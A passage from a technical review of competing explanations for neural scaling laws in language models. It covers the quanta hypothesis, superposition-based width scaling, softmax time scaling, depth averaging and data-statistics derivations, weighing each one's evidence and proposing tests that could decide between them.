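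The team then ranked the groups by size. A parameter exponent of 0.083 implies that group size should fall as rank to the power −1.083, and the measured slope was −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the measurement is consistent with the prediction but also with many other values. Barkeshli and colleagues report that allowing for a floor on the loss nearly doubles the exponent for these models, which would move the prediction to about −1.16. The Chinchilla exponent of 0.34 implies a slope of −1.34, which is also within the error. On the parity task, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1.

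This is some evidence for the presence test, since gradients come from inside the network and not from the scaling curve. But spectral clustering divides any set of tokens into as many groups as the researcher requests, so finding groups does not show that the skills are discrete. The method also covered only tokens that a very small model already predicted well, but the exponent depends on the quanta that such a model lacks.

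### Smooth curves and random seeds

If most tokens improve gradually, the simplest conclusion is that learning is gradual. The quanta hypothesis instead explains the gradual improvement by treating these tokens as polygenic, meaning that each benefits from many quanta that each add a small step. This explanation is hard to refute because, with losses from seven model sizes, at most six steps can reproduce any curve that never rises, whatever happened inside the models. In a January 2026 web essay, Michaud worries that polygenic tokens are like epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to planetary orbits to preserve a theory.

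Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found more localised changes in a much larger study, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, which analysed more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They fitted the loss on each token with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with a plateau before and after a drop, and defined the centre of the drop as the token's learning time. Drops at different times had similar shapes, and the number of tokens learned at each time followed an approximate power law. Combining the learning times with one average drop shape reproduced the slope of the overall loss curve, whether they varied training steps, data or model size.

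Part of this agreement was guaranteed, because the overall loss is the average of the token losses from which the team had obtained the learning times. The result also shows that the timing explains the curve's form even if every token's loss drops with the same shape. It does not show that most tokens depend on a single quantum, because a sigmoid has only one drop and fitting it to a token's loss picks out the largest change. The team also measured only losses and did not examine modules.

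Wang and colleagues intervened on training by giving more weight to samples whose tokens the model was due to learn in a chosen period, and the validation loss fell 11% faster. This supports the claim that learning times matter, but faster training does not imply a different scaling exponent.

Sudden drops could also be accidents of a particular run. Michaud and colleagues had only one run at each model size and suggested training several with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports such an experiment, which tested whether small models trained on addition could handle longer numbers than those in training. At many model sizes, results from different seeds formed two clusters, one high and one low. As model size increased, performance could therefore jump suddenly with one seed but improve steadily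 with another.

The first assumption predicts two clusters, since a model either has the skill or lacks it. The result is harder to reconcile with the second assumption, because model size does not determine which skills the model has. But the average loss still follows the scaling law n^−a, with only the coefficient changed, if the probability that a network with room for n quanta has learned quantum k depends only on the ratio k/n and is close to 1 for the most common quanta.

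Seeds may matter less for ordinary text. Wang and colleagues compared three runs and found that the loss on a given token fell at similar times in all three. Adding numbers longer than any in the training data is a different kind of test, because training does not directly reward success on it.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

The quanta hypothesis was partly a response to reports that large models suddenly acquire new abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' performance would not predict it. If scaling adds discrete skills, the same process produces both the sudden abilities and the smooth average loss.

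Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness may come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a problem has a ten-token answer and counts as solved only if every token is right. If a model's accuracy on each token rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, and errors are independent, its score rises from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although the model improved steadily. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument as saying that exact-match scores jump while the underlying token probabilities change smoothly.

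This undermines many of the examples that made discrete skills seem plausible. It does not apply directly to the evidence from individual tokens, because Michaud and colleagues measured cross-entropy, which has no threshold for success. Another survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that some jumps remain under continuous metrics, and lists the two clusters across random seeds among them. Averages can also hide real jumps. Kangaslahti and colleagues, cited in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), found breakthroughs when they separated a language model's loss by groups of examples.

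The dispute has not settled whether learning is discrete. Michaud and colleagues said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything models learn is discrete, and allowed that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. Their theory is also compatible with both sudden and gradual improvement on a given task, because performance jumps if the quanta the task requires are close together on the list and improves gradually if they are far apart. To predict which will happen, someone would have to locate the quanta before measuring performance.

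### When data exponents are too high

For any positive a, a/(a+1) is less than a, so the theory predicts that loss falls more slowly with data than with parameters. The original Chinchilla exponents fit this prediction, but in the refit the data exponent is slightly larger than the parameter exponent.

The optimiser may be responsible. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two sparse parity subtasks, one ten times as common as the other. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, the rare subtask would have taken ten times as long. It took only about twice as long, and the network began to learn it rapidly just as it finished learning the common one. The team, which included Michaud and Tegmark, called this the Domino effect.

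They explain it with a simple optimiser that looks only at whether each parameter should rise or fall and moves every parameter by the same amount. While the network is learning the common skill, that skill's larger gradient determines nearly all the directions. Once the network has learned it, the rare skill's gradient determines them, however small it is, and the network learns the rare skill just as quickly. Learning n skills therefore takes time proportional to n, and the loss falls with training steps with exponent a, the same as for parameters. Adam, the optimiser most language-model developers have used, behaves in an intermediate way. When Liu and colleagues repeated the multitask parity experiment with several Adam settings, the exponents changed, and under the best settings they tended to lie between the two predictions.

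Equal exponents are closer to the refit, but the Domino rule cannot hold indefinitely. After S steps, the network would be learning skill number n ∝ S, whose frequency is proportional to S^−(a+1). The number of examples it had seen of that skill would be proportional to S × S^−(a+1) = S^−a, which shrinks towards zero, so the network would eventually have to learn skills without having seen any examples of them. Before then, the number of examples must limit learning again, and the exponent should return to a/(a+1).

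Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, offer a more flexible version of the theory. They do not require each pattern to be fully learned or fully unknown. They assume a frontier, a rank below which the network has learned nearly everything and above which it has learned almost nothing. The loss is the total frequency of the patterns beyond the frontier, and each resource moves the frontier at a different rate:

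- With parameters, it advances as N^γ, where γ is between 0 and 1 and depends on how efficiently the architecture stores patterns. The parameter exponent is γa.
- With data, it advances as D^(1/(a+1)), regardless of how many examples of a pattern the network needs. The data exponent is a/(a+1), as before.
- With training steps, the exponent is a/((a+1)β), where β measures how strongly training favours common patterns. A calculation for deep linear networks gives a β of at least 2.

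In an artificial task with 1,000 patterns, they measured γ = 0.53 and β = 2.03. A γ below 1 can reverse the order of the exponents. The refitted values of 0.35 and 0.37 correspond to a = 0.59 and γ = 0.60, which is close to the measured 0.53.

This rescue makes the theory less predictive, because two adjustable constants let it fit a wide range of exponent pairs, whereas the original theory predicted the data exponent from the parameter exponent. The value of β is another problem. The Chinchilla fits assume that models see each token about once, so more data also means more steps. With a β of 2.03, the step exponent would be only 0.37/2.03 = 0.18, and the slower process should determine the loss. However, the calculation of β assumes plain gradient descent, and the Domino experiments suggest that Adam learns rare skills faster.

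### Trading parameters for data

In the simplest quanta model, parameters and data each limit the number of quanta a network can learn, and the lower limit determines that number. Adding parameters to a network that lacks data should then have no effect. In practice, developers can compensate for a shortage of one with more of the other. Michaud and colleagues list this discrepancy as a limitation of their model. Zou and colleagues keep a similar rule, in which the tightest limit determines the loss.

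The original Chinchilla fit shows roughly how large the discrepancy is. For Chinchilla itself, the data term is about twice as large as the model-size term. Under a strict bottleneck, only the larger term would count, so doubling the parameters would not lower the loss. The additive formula predicts that doubling the parameters would lower the loss more than half as much as doubling the data would.

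A sum of two positive terms is at most twice the larger one, so choosing between the sum and the larger term doesn't affect the exponents when one term is much larger. But developers try to balance the two resources, and the difference is greatest near that balance. Zou and colleagues also attribute the disagreement between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's rules for allocating compute to different active bottlenecks, but the experiments by Porian and colleagues do not support this.

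Newer measurements favour a formula between a strict bottleneck and a simple sum. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on limited sets of text. Having less text raised the loss more for larger models, which is inconsistent with the additive formula. A bottleneck explains this, because a small model has no room to learn more from the extra text. But the strict form is too abrupt, and the best-fitting formula, SoftQ, is a softened bottleneck based on the idea of learning skills. It outperformed both the Chinchilla formula and a joint law that Michaud published in 2026.

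Videau and colleagues found that extra data usually help larger models more, which also suggests a soft bottleneck. Their formula raises the sum of two terms to a power k. Any k between 0 and 1 produces this pattern, and as k approaches 0, with the terms rescaled to keep their separate exponents, the formula approaches a strict bottleneck. A soft bottleneck is therefore a promising description of the joint curve, but it does not require discrete skills, since gradual skills that need both parameters and data could also produce one.

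### Skills that improve gradually or depend on one another

In *A Resource Model for Neural Scaling Laws*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) assume the opposite, that a network improves at all its subtasks together. The resource in their model is neurons. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons to compute x², with a penalty that encouraged it to leave neurons unused. They varied the importance of accuracy relative to the penalty to get networks that used different numbers of neurons. The error was roughly inversely proportional to the number used.

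They then gave a network two such functions to compute at once. Each neuron served one function or the other, and the ratio between the two groups stayed constant as the total number of neurons in use, n, grew. An optimal division would also keep this ratio constant. If the total error is w₁/n₁ + w₂/n₂, where n₁ + n₂ = n, the error is smallest when n₁/n₂ = √(w₁/w₂), whatever the value of n. Both parts of the error then shrink as 1/n, and so does their sum.

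To apply this to language models, Song and colleagues assume that n is proportional to the network's width and that developers increase depth in proportion to width. The parameter count N then grows as width² × depth, or n³, so the loss falls as N^(−1/3). The exponent is very close to Chinchilla's 0.34, and the derivation requires neither discrete skills nor power-law frequencies. They caution that the match "could be a pure coincidence".

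That possibility is worth taking seriously, partly because the team could not explain why the error was inversely proportional to the number of neurons. They had suspected that groups of neurons made independent errors that cancelled out, but the errors were strongly correlated. Also, no neuron in the two-function experiment served both functions, whereas superposition is common in language models.

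The assumption about width also conflicts with an early result. At a fixed parameter count, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changes the width by a factor of about 3.4. If only width matters, the reducible loss should change by the same factor, but Kaplan and colleagues found that such a change in shape made little difference. Depth may matter more in very shallow networks, but the model has no term for it. Song and colleagues offer a test. If current models are already deep enough, widening them without adding layers should raise the exponent to 1/2.

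The two accounts also make different predictions for individual tokens. If every subtask improves in proportion, a larger model should reduce the reducible loss by about the same percentage on every token. Neither this prediction nor the simplest quanta model fits all the Pythia tokens, because loss drops sharply on some and gradually on many others. A network might learn a skill suddenly in a crude form and then refine it as more neurons become available. Both processes would then contribute to the curve, and the exponent would depend on how much each contributed.

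Both accounts also simplify by treating skills as independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes the quanta hypothesis for this and notes that models learn patterns of a few consecutive tokens before longer ones. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. A network cannot multiply long numbers reliably before it can add, however often multiplication appears in its training data.

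When some skills depend on others, frequency alone does not determine the order of learning. A common skill may have to be learned after a rare one, which delays the reduction in loss it would bring. The exponent may not change if such delays are short compared with the length of the list of skills, but it can if they grow with scale, as Wang's *Coupled Scaling* showed for components learned out of order. Liu and colleagues also produced the Domino effect by making one parity task depend on another, so we cannot tell from sequential learning alone whether skills compete during optimisation or build on each other.

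### An experiment that could count against the hypothesis

In 1964 the biophysicist John Platt argued that sciences advance fastest when researchers list several rival hypotheses and then choose an experiment that will exclude at least one, a method he called strong inference. Michaud appeals to this method in the 2026 essay but concedes that no clean experiment could now falsify the quanta hypothesis.

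The main obstacle is that there is no agreed test for whether a skill is indivisible. If a skill appears to develop gradually, a defender of the hypothesis can divide it into smaller quanta, and the theory has no rule for when to stop. A testable definition would have to identify quanta by the network's internal components, not by the shape of a loss curve. For example, a quantum could be a set of components whose removal raises the loss on a specific group of tokens to the level of a network that never learned the skill, while barely changing the loss on other tokens. Sparse-autoencoder features are one candidate for these components.

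Researchers could then train many networks of the same size with different seeds and measure the effect of removing each candidate. If quanta are discrete, the effects should form two clusters, one near zero and one near the full amount. A continuous spread would contradict the first assumption. Counting the candidates that affect a given token would also limit how many quanta could be used to explain that token's smooth curve.

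A second experiment would change how often the quanta are used. If researchers had a list of quanta whose use fell as k^−1.34, they could reweight the training and test text so that it fell as k^−1.5, then retrain a whole family of models. The quanta model would predict a rise in the parameter exponent from 0.34 to 0.50 and in the data exponent from 0.25 to 0.33. The Domino rule would also predict an exponent of 0.50 for training steps, while the resource model would predict that the parameter exponent stays at one third. In the parity task, where the experimenters set the frequencies, the exponents did change with a. To repeat the experiment with natural text, researchers would first need a way to measure the frequencies that recovers the known slope of −1.4 in the parity task. Gradient clustering did not recover that slope.

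## Superposition as an explanation of the power law

The quanta hypothesis assumes that a network either has a skill or lacks it. Yizhou Liu, Jeff Gore and their collaborators at MIT assume instead that a language model represents every feature, but all of them imperfectly, because they share too few dimensions. On this account, wider models have a lower loss because their features interfere less. The group took the idea of superposition from interpretability, where it explained why single neurons respond to unrelated things.

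### Two features in one dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a network small enough to understand completely. Its input x is a list of n feature strengths, most of them zero. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction assigned to one feature, and b is an adjustable constant for each output. With five features and two dimensions, the network gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and does not represent the rest if the features are usually active. If they are rarely active, it represents more than two, with some interference between them.

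Suppose features A and B, each with strength 1 when active, share a single dimension, with A pointing to +1 and B to −1. When only A is active, the outputs are 1 for A and ReLU(−1) = 0 for B, which is correct. When both are active they cancel, so both outputs are 0 and the squared error is 2. If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, the average error is 2p². Representing A alone and always guessing p for B gives an average error of p(1 − p). Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one third. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.09 without it, while at p = 0.5 it is 0.50 with sharing and 0.25 without it.

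### Weak and strong superposition

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a version of this network to study how the loss depends on the width m. It uses weight decay to vary the amount of superposition without changing the data. With ordinary weight decay, only the most frequent features keep long vectors and the network drops the others. Negative weight decay makes the weights grow, so every feature keeps a long vector and the vectors have to overlap.

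When superposition was weak, the loss came from the dropped features. If the frequency of feature i is proportional to i^−α, the total frequency of the dropped features falls as m^−(α−1), as in the spectral account and the quanta model. The loss in this case follows a power law only if the frequencies do. When superposition was strong, the loss fell roughly as 1/m whether the frequencies declined linearly, exponentially or as a power law.

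The two regimes differ greatly when features are distributed like words. Suppose there are 50,000 features and each one's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. A network of width m that represents only the m most common features would miss 34% of all occurrences at a width of 1,000, 28% at 2,000 and 22% at 4,000. Under strong superposition, the loss would halve with each doubling of width.

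The 1/m law fails when the frequencies are very uneven. In the extreme case where only one feature occurs, the loss is zero at any width. For less extreme cases, Liu and colleagues tentatively suggest that the loss follows the total frequency of the features ranked beyond about m²/2, which would give an exponent of 2(α − 1), or 2 when α is 2. The law still holds for many distributions, including word frequencies, where α is near 1.

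### Why interference shrinks as the width grows

The 1/m law follows from the geometry of random directions:

1. Take a vector of length 1 that points in a random direction in m dimensions. Its squared coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each averages 1/m.
2. To find its overlap with another vector of length 1, turn the axes until the other vector lies along the first one. The overlap is then the first coordinate, so the mean squared overlap is 1/m.
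3. When one feature is active with strength 1, the output for any other feature receives a false signal equal to their overlap. The mean squared error is 1/m.
4. If k features are active, their false signals have random signs, so the mean squares add up to k/m.

With 20 active features, the mean squared error in each output is 0.020 at a width of 1,000, 0.010 at 2,000 and 0.005 at 4,000. The ReLU and the constants b can remove part of this error, but the group says they don't change how it scales.

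Training can find directions that overlap less than random ones, but not much less. For n vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, the mean squared overlap between pairs is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), which is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. Arrangements that reach this bound with equal overlaps between all pairs are called equiangular tight frames, and the vectors in the toy networks moved towards them.

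The bound also implies that the law must end as the width approaches the number of features. With 50,000 features, the minimum interference is 8% below 1/m at a width of 4,096, half of 1/m at 25,000, and zero at 50,000, where every feature can have a direction perpendicular to all the others.

### Token vectors in open language models

The last layer of a language model contains a vector for each token in its vocabulary. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying that token's vector with the final activations. Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features, a simplification they call naive, and examined these vectors in the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families of open models. The models ranged from roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*. The models represented all the tokens,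 and the squared overlaps between token vectors shrank as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04.

The corresponding exponent for Chinchilla's models was 0.88. Their parameter counts grow as width to the power 2.52, so a parameter exponent of 0.35 becomes a width exponent of 0.35 × 2.52 = 0.88. This conversion treats the whole improvement as an effect of width, although the larger models were also deeper.

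Measuring the vectors is independent of measuring the loss, as the presence test requires. However, 50,000 vectors must overlap in 4,096 dimensions, and even untrained random vectors would have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. The measurement rules out weak superposition of tokens, in which the vectors of rare tokens would have shrunk to almost nothing, but it doesn't show that overlap between token vectors causes the part of the loss that shrinks with width. Token vectors are also different from the features that sparse autoencoders find in the middle layers, and nobody knows how many such features a model needs.

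Variance-limited scaling also gives 1/width, so an exponent of 1 does not identify superposition as the cause either. The mechanisms are nearly opposite, since in variance-limited scaling many neurons serve the same task and their errors average out, whereas superposition occurs when there are more features than neurons.

According to The Decoder, the researchers expect the width law to break down once a model's width equals its vocabulary size. Liu later wrote that the loss terms will not level off above zero at any finite scale. The two statements are compatible, because the interference would disappear at that width instead of levelling off. The law could also continue beyond that width if a model needs many more features than there are tokens in its vocabulary.

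### Training time and the softmax

The group attributes the effect of training time to softmax, the last step of a language model. Softmax turns the token scores, called logits, into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each by their sum. A model can give one token nearly all the probability only if that token's logit is far above the others. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem to a one-layer student network that learns to imitate a fixed teacher of the same form. The loss fell roughly exponentially when the teacher's probabilities were nearly uniform, but as a power law with an exponent close to 1/3 when they were sharply peaked.

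Their derivation borrows an expansion from statistical physics, but a case with two tokens gives the same result:

1. Suppose the student already knows which token the teacher prefers in each context and only has to become more confident. The gap between its two logits is βz, where β is the overall spread of the logits and z varies between contexts like a standard bell curve.
2. The loss is tiny wherever the gap is large, so almost all of it comes from contexts where βz is close to zero. The proportion of such contexts shrinks as 1/β. If the teacher is always certain, the average loss is about 0.065 when β is 10 and 0.033 when β is 20.
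3. Gradient descent increases β at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is proportional to 1/β².
4. Therefore β³ grows in proportion to the training time τ, β grows as τ^(1/3), and the loss falls as τ^(−1/3).

Here τ is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps, which is proportional to the number of steps if the rate is constant. Halving this part of the loss takes eight times as much training.

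The shape of the bell curve affects only the coefficient, but the exponent depends on how often z comes near zero. If z never did, the loss would fall exponentially with β, and the same reasoning would give 1/τ. Liu and colleagues assume a generic distribution, in which z is near zero often enough. In their experiments, the exponent stayed at 1/3 with power-law structure in the inputs, with extra layers, and when the task was switched to classifying handwritten digits.

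To check whether language is peaked enough, they used Chinchilla's irreducible loss of 1.69 nats as an upper limit on the entropy of the next token. Bell-curve logits need a spread of 6.87 to produce that entropy, which is above the value of about 4.55 where the peaked regime begins. They then fitted the loss of Pythia models at successive points in training with a power of τ plus a constant. The exponents were close to 1/3, and the curves for different model sizes coincided once the constants were subtracted. The Olmo models gave similar results.

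The derivation can also be tested against the spread of the logits inside the networks. In Pythia, the spread first grew with an exponent near 1/3, as the derivation requires, but then it stopped growing while the loss kept falling at the same rate. The same happened in the toy network with weight decay, which was also used to train Pythia. Liu and colleagues attribute the later improvement to changes in the direction of the weights, but they have only a heuristic argument for why this should give the same exponent. The derivation therefore explains the early part of the power law better than the late part.

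Attention heads use softmax functions too. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) reports that each softmax learning a peaked distribution can add its own τ^(−1/3) term to the loss. This makes the exponent more robust, but we cannot identify from the loss curve which softmax is slowing training.

### Depth and averaging

A transformer layer adds an update to the activations it receives and passes on the sum. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways a network might use its layers. Successive layers could build increasingly abstract representations. They could follow a smooth path in small steps, so that more layers trace the path more accurately. Or many layers could make much the same correction, with errors that partly cancel.

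The team measured how far each layer turns the activation vector. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the outermost layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, and the middle layers turned it by much smaller angles that were similar to one another. This was true for 99.6% of tokens, and the exceptions that the team checked were the first tokens of documents. In deeper models, each middle layer turned the vector by a smaller angle, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. If extra layers added new levels of abstraction, the existing layers should have kept turning the vector by the same amount.

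If the layers average out one another's errors, the loss from those errors is proportional to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers. Each layer contributes an error proportional to 1/ℓ. Independent errors add up like the steps of a random walk, so the total error is proportional to √ℓ × 1/ℓ, or 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows as the square of the error, which gives 1/ℓ. Going from 12 layers to 48 therefore halves the total error and divides the resulting loss by four. For a smooth path, each layer's error is proportional to 1/ℓ², and the same calculation gives a loss proportional to 1/ℓ³.

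Both exponents appeared in toy networks when students with 6 to 48 layers were trained to imitate a 128-layer teacher. When the teacher's layers were unrelated, the exponent was close to 1. When they were identical, which makes the path smooth, the exponent rose to about 3 as training converged. But it stayed near 1 when the teacher's outputs were sharply peaked, because training was so slow that the students had not converged.

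That exception matters because, under the group's own time law, language models learn peaked distributions slowly. Liu and colleagues set it aside because they want to explain the effect of depth after convergence, but they estimated the depth exponent from Chinchilla runs that had not converged. Their better evidence comes from the activations. Neighbouring layers make almost uncorrelated updates, whereas steps along a smooth path should point in similar directions. They concede that they cannot rule out other mechanisms that would produce the same exponent and similar activations.

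Earlier experiments also fit the averaging account. *On residual network depth* (2025) reports that removing one block from a network with such additive layers degrades its performance gradually, much like removing one member of an ensemble, while removing a layer from a plain network is catastrophic. The layers being averaged need not all do the same thing. When Liu and colleagues traced how a Pythia model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown", they found an earlier group of layers that gathers information about the landmark and a later group that extracts "Seattle". Deeper networks might have more layers in each group without having more groups.

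### One formula for width, depth and training

Liu and Gore add the three terms to an irreducible loss:

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + E

The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ depend on the data and the architecture, and the exponents are supposed to be the same for all current language models.

The Chinchilla exponent for parameters then follows from choosing the ratio of width to depth that minimizes loss. A transformer has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters, so at a fixed N, making the network 1% wider makes it 2% shallower. The width term, c₂/m, falls by 1% and the depth term, c₃/ℓ, rises by 2%. At the best ratio these changes cancel, so c₂/m = 2c₃/ℓ and m/ℓ = c₂/(2c₃), whatever the size of the model. If m and ℓ grow in proportion, their combined loss falls as N^(−1/3), by the same argument as in the resource model.

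When a model sees each token only once, τ is roughly proportional to the number of tokens D, so the data exponent is also 1/3. With equal exponents, the best allocation of compute increases both N and D as C^(1/2). The reducible loss therefore falls as C^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much compute.

With the constants fitted to Chinchilla's training runs, the best ratio of width to depth is 381/(2 × 2.98), or about 64. For Chinchilla itself, which has a width of 8,192 and 80 layers, the terms are:

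- width: 381/8,192 = 0.047
- depth: 2.98/80 = 0.037
- data: 1,084/(1.4 trillion)^(1/3) = 0.097
- predicted loss: 1.785 + 0.047 + 0.037 + 0.097 = 1.97 nats

This is the same total as in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, with a lower floor and a larger data term. Liu and Gore also fitted the exponents freely as a check:

| Models | Exponents when fitted freely | Best ratio of width to depth | Best number of tokens per parameter |
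|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Time 0.31 to 0.37 | 37 ± 7 | 60 ± 38 |
| Chinchilla | Width 0.87 ± 0.06, depth 0.97 ± 0.20, data 0.34 ± 0.01 | 64 ± 6 | 36 ± 2 |
| Farseer | Parameters 0.30 ± 0.01, data 0.35 ± 0.01 | Unknown, since width and depth always grew together | 21.3 ± 0.5 |

### How much the fits can tell apart

Most of the free exponents are near the predicted values, but some differ from them by more than their error margins. Farseer's parameter exponent is more than three standard errors below one third, and Chinchilla's width exponent is about two standard errors below 1. These margins also don't account for the choice of which runs to include. An earlier fit, to about 200 of the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, gave 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The later fit, to 235 runs, gave 0.34 ± 0.01 for data, four standard errors higher.

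Liu and Gore excluded the 10 Chinchilla runs with the least data and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss, a fifth of the total. They argue that the formula should hold only for large, well-trained models. But they held the exponents fixed and chose the cut-offs that made the fitted constants most precise, which may favour runs that the formula fits well.

Pythia covers too narrow a range to test the depth law. Liu and Gore used six models, with 16 to 36 layers, to fit three constants. With adjusted constants, a 1/ℓ² depth term could match their fitted 1/ℓ term at both ends of this range. The two curves would differ by at most 0.024 nats in between, and adjusting the width term could hide part of that difference. Liu and Gore acknowledge that Pythia's evidence is less conclusive for the width and depth laws than for the time law.

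Their test of the compute law is not fully independent either, because they grouped runs with similar compute and found the best model size in each group by fitting a curve whose exponents they had already fixed at one third. The best losses then followed C^(−1/6) closely for both Chinchilla and Farseer, but a formula with slightly different exponents might have fit as well.

The simple sum is another weak point, because Videau and colleagues found that model size and data interact in the Farseer runs. Liu and Gore expect such interactions to weaken as models grow, but they have not measured how quickly.

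An old experiment on network shape is harder to reconcile with the formula. Kaplan and colleagues found that a network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers, a width of 1,600 and nearly the same number of parameters. The difference is about 0.07 nats, but the formula predicts 0.29 with Chinchilla's constants. Six layers may be too few for the depth law to hold, and the Kaplan and Chinchilla teams trained on different text. A depth constant half as large would also remove the discrepancy. Since the constants for Pythia and Chinchilla already differ by a factor of 2.4, the formula rules out very little about shape until someone can predict its constants.

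### Changing the mechanism

All three laws can be derived in simplified settings, but the final step, adding them together, is an assumption. The group also altered each proposed mechanism in toy networks and found that the curve changed as a result. Nobody appears to have tried this in a family of language models.

| Law | What researchers measured inside language models | What changed the curve in toy networks |
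|---|---|---|
| Width | Overlaps between token vectors shrink as 1/width | Weight decay, which weakened superposition and let the data set the exponent |
| Time | The spread of the logits grows as predicted, then stops | Less peaked targets, which removed the power law |
| Depth | Middle layers make small, nearly uncorrelated updates | Identical teacher layers, which raised the exponent from 1 to 3 |

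nGPT, an Nvidia design that forces internal vectors onto a sphere, is the closest thing to an intervention on superposition in a language model. The Decoder presents it as a model that encourages superposition and so should perform better at the same size. But nGPT differs from a standard transformer in other ways, and better performance at one size does not show whether the exponent changed or only the coefficient.

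A proper test would be to train models of many widths with superposition weakened by a fixed amount. If rare tokens lost their vectors, the loss should fall with width much more slowly than 1/m, as in the example with 50,000 features. Weight decay would be a poor way to weaken superposition here, because it also limits the size of the logits, which interferes with the time law. Researchers would have to suppress the rare tokens' vectors without limiting the scale of the other logits.

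A second approach would remove the interference directly. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study connections that exist only because features overlap. They regard these connections as a central obstacle to moving from explanations of single examples to a general account of a model's circuits. If researchers could identify and cancel such connections in a language model, the loss should fall, and the width law implies that the improvement should halve each time the width doubles. Observing this pattern would connect a mechanism found inside networks to the slope of the curve, which the measurements of token vectors do not do.

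### Fixed exponents and variable coefficients

Liu and Gore conclude that current language models form one universality class, defined by an exponent of 1/3 for training time and 1 for both width and depth, in which the structure of the data mostly changes the coefficients. They acknowledge that this hypothesis needs further verification, but argue that the key to improving models in the near term is to study the coefficients by measuring how each responds to controlled changes in text, architecture and optimiser. As an example, they cite reports that the optimiser Muon trains models faster than Adam by a constant factor without changing the exponent much. If the exponents are fixed, the coefficients also determine the best model shape and number of tokens per parameter.

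The evidence for fixed exponents is weaker outside large language models trained on ordinary text. In experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues, the data exponent of small transformers ranged from 0.41 on web pages to 1.36 on walks through a large random graph. If Liu and Gore replied that two-layer networks or random walks belong to a different class, they would need to define that class in advance. They make a similar reply to a theory that predicts lower exponents from the statistics of text, suggesting that the theory describes an earlier stage of training.

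They also argue that training is limited by the number of steps, not the supply of new text, provided that the text is good and varied enough. If so, repeating a large dataset should continue the same power law. Xu and colleagues found that limited text hurts larger models more, even when they train on it repeatedly, so larger models must need more text for this to hold.

The theory's most distinctive predictions concern changes that would remove one of its mechanisms. Liu considers networks whose layers build on one another instead of averaging, and output layers that first choose a group of likely tokens and so avoid very peaked distributions. In the best case, each change would replace a power law with exponential improvement, and the corresponding term would no longer limit scaling:

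| Terms that still follow a power law | Reducible loss with the best use of compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Width, depth and time | C^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| Width and time | C^(−1/5) | 32 times |
| Width and depth | C^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| Width only | C^(−1/2) | 4 times |

Liu presents these as optimistic estimates and is less confident about the change to the output layer, because the model would still search the whole vocabulary. Even a partial success would be much stronger evidence for the proposed class than another fit to existing runs if a network with more varied layers had a steeper scaling curve and changes to the text moved only the curve's coefficients.

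## Deriving scaling laws from data and training dynamics

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculated the data exponent from two properties of a text, without fitting anything to the loss curve they were trying to predict. They reached the opposite conclusion to Liu and Gore, whose account implies that the statistics of text hardly affect scaling exponents. Their work is the best case so far for the principles-first route.

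### How more text makes longer contexts useful

A network trained on very little text can learn which tokens usually follow one another directly. The influence of a token 30 positions back is much weaker, and in a small sample it looks like coincidence. Cagnetta and colleagues argue that more text helps mainly by making these distant relationships detectable. Their derivation has five steps:

1. For each distance n, count how often every pair of tokens occurs n positions apart, and subtract the frequency expected if the two were unrelated. The strength of the strongest pattern in the resulting table (its largest singular value) falls with distance as n^−β.
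2. In a sample of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent patterns with a strength of about 1/√D. A real pattern stands out only if n^−β is larger than this, so detecting it takes a number of tokens proportional to n^(2β).
3. A network trained on D tokens can therefore use a context whose length is proportional to D^(1/(2β)).
4. Longer contexts make the next token more predictable, with diminishing returns. The entropy of the next token, given the previous n tokens, approaches its limit as n^−γ.
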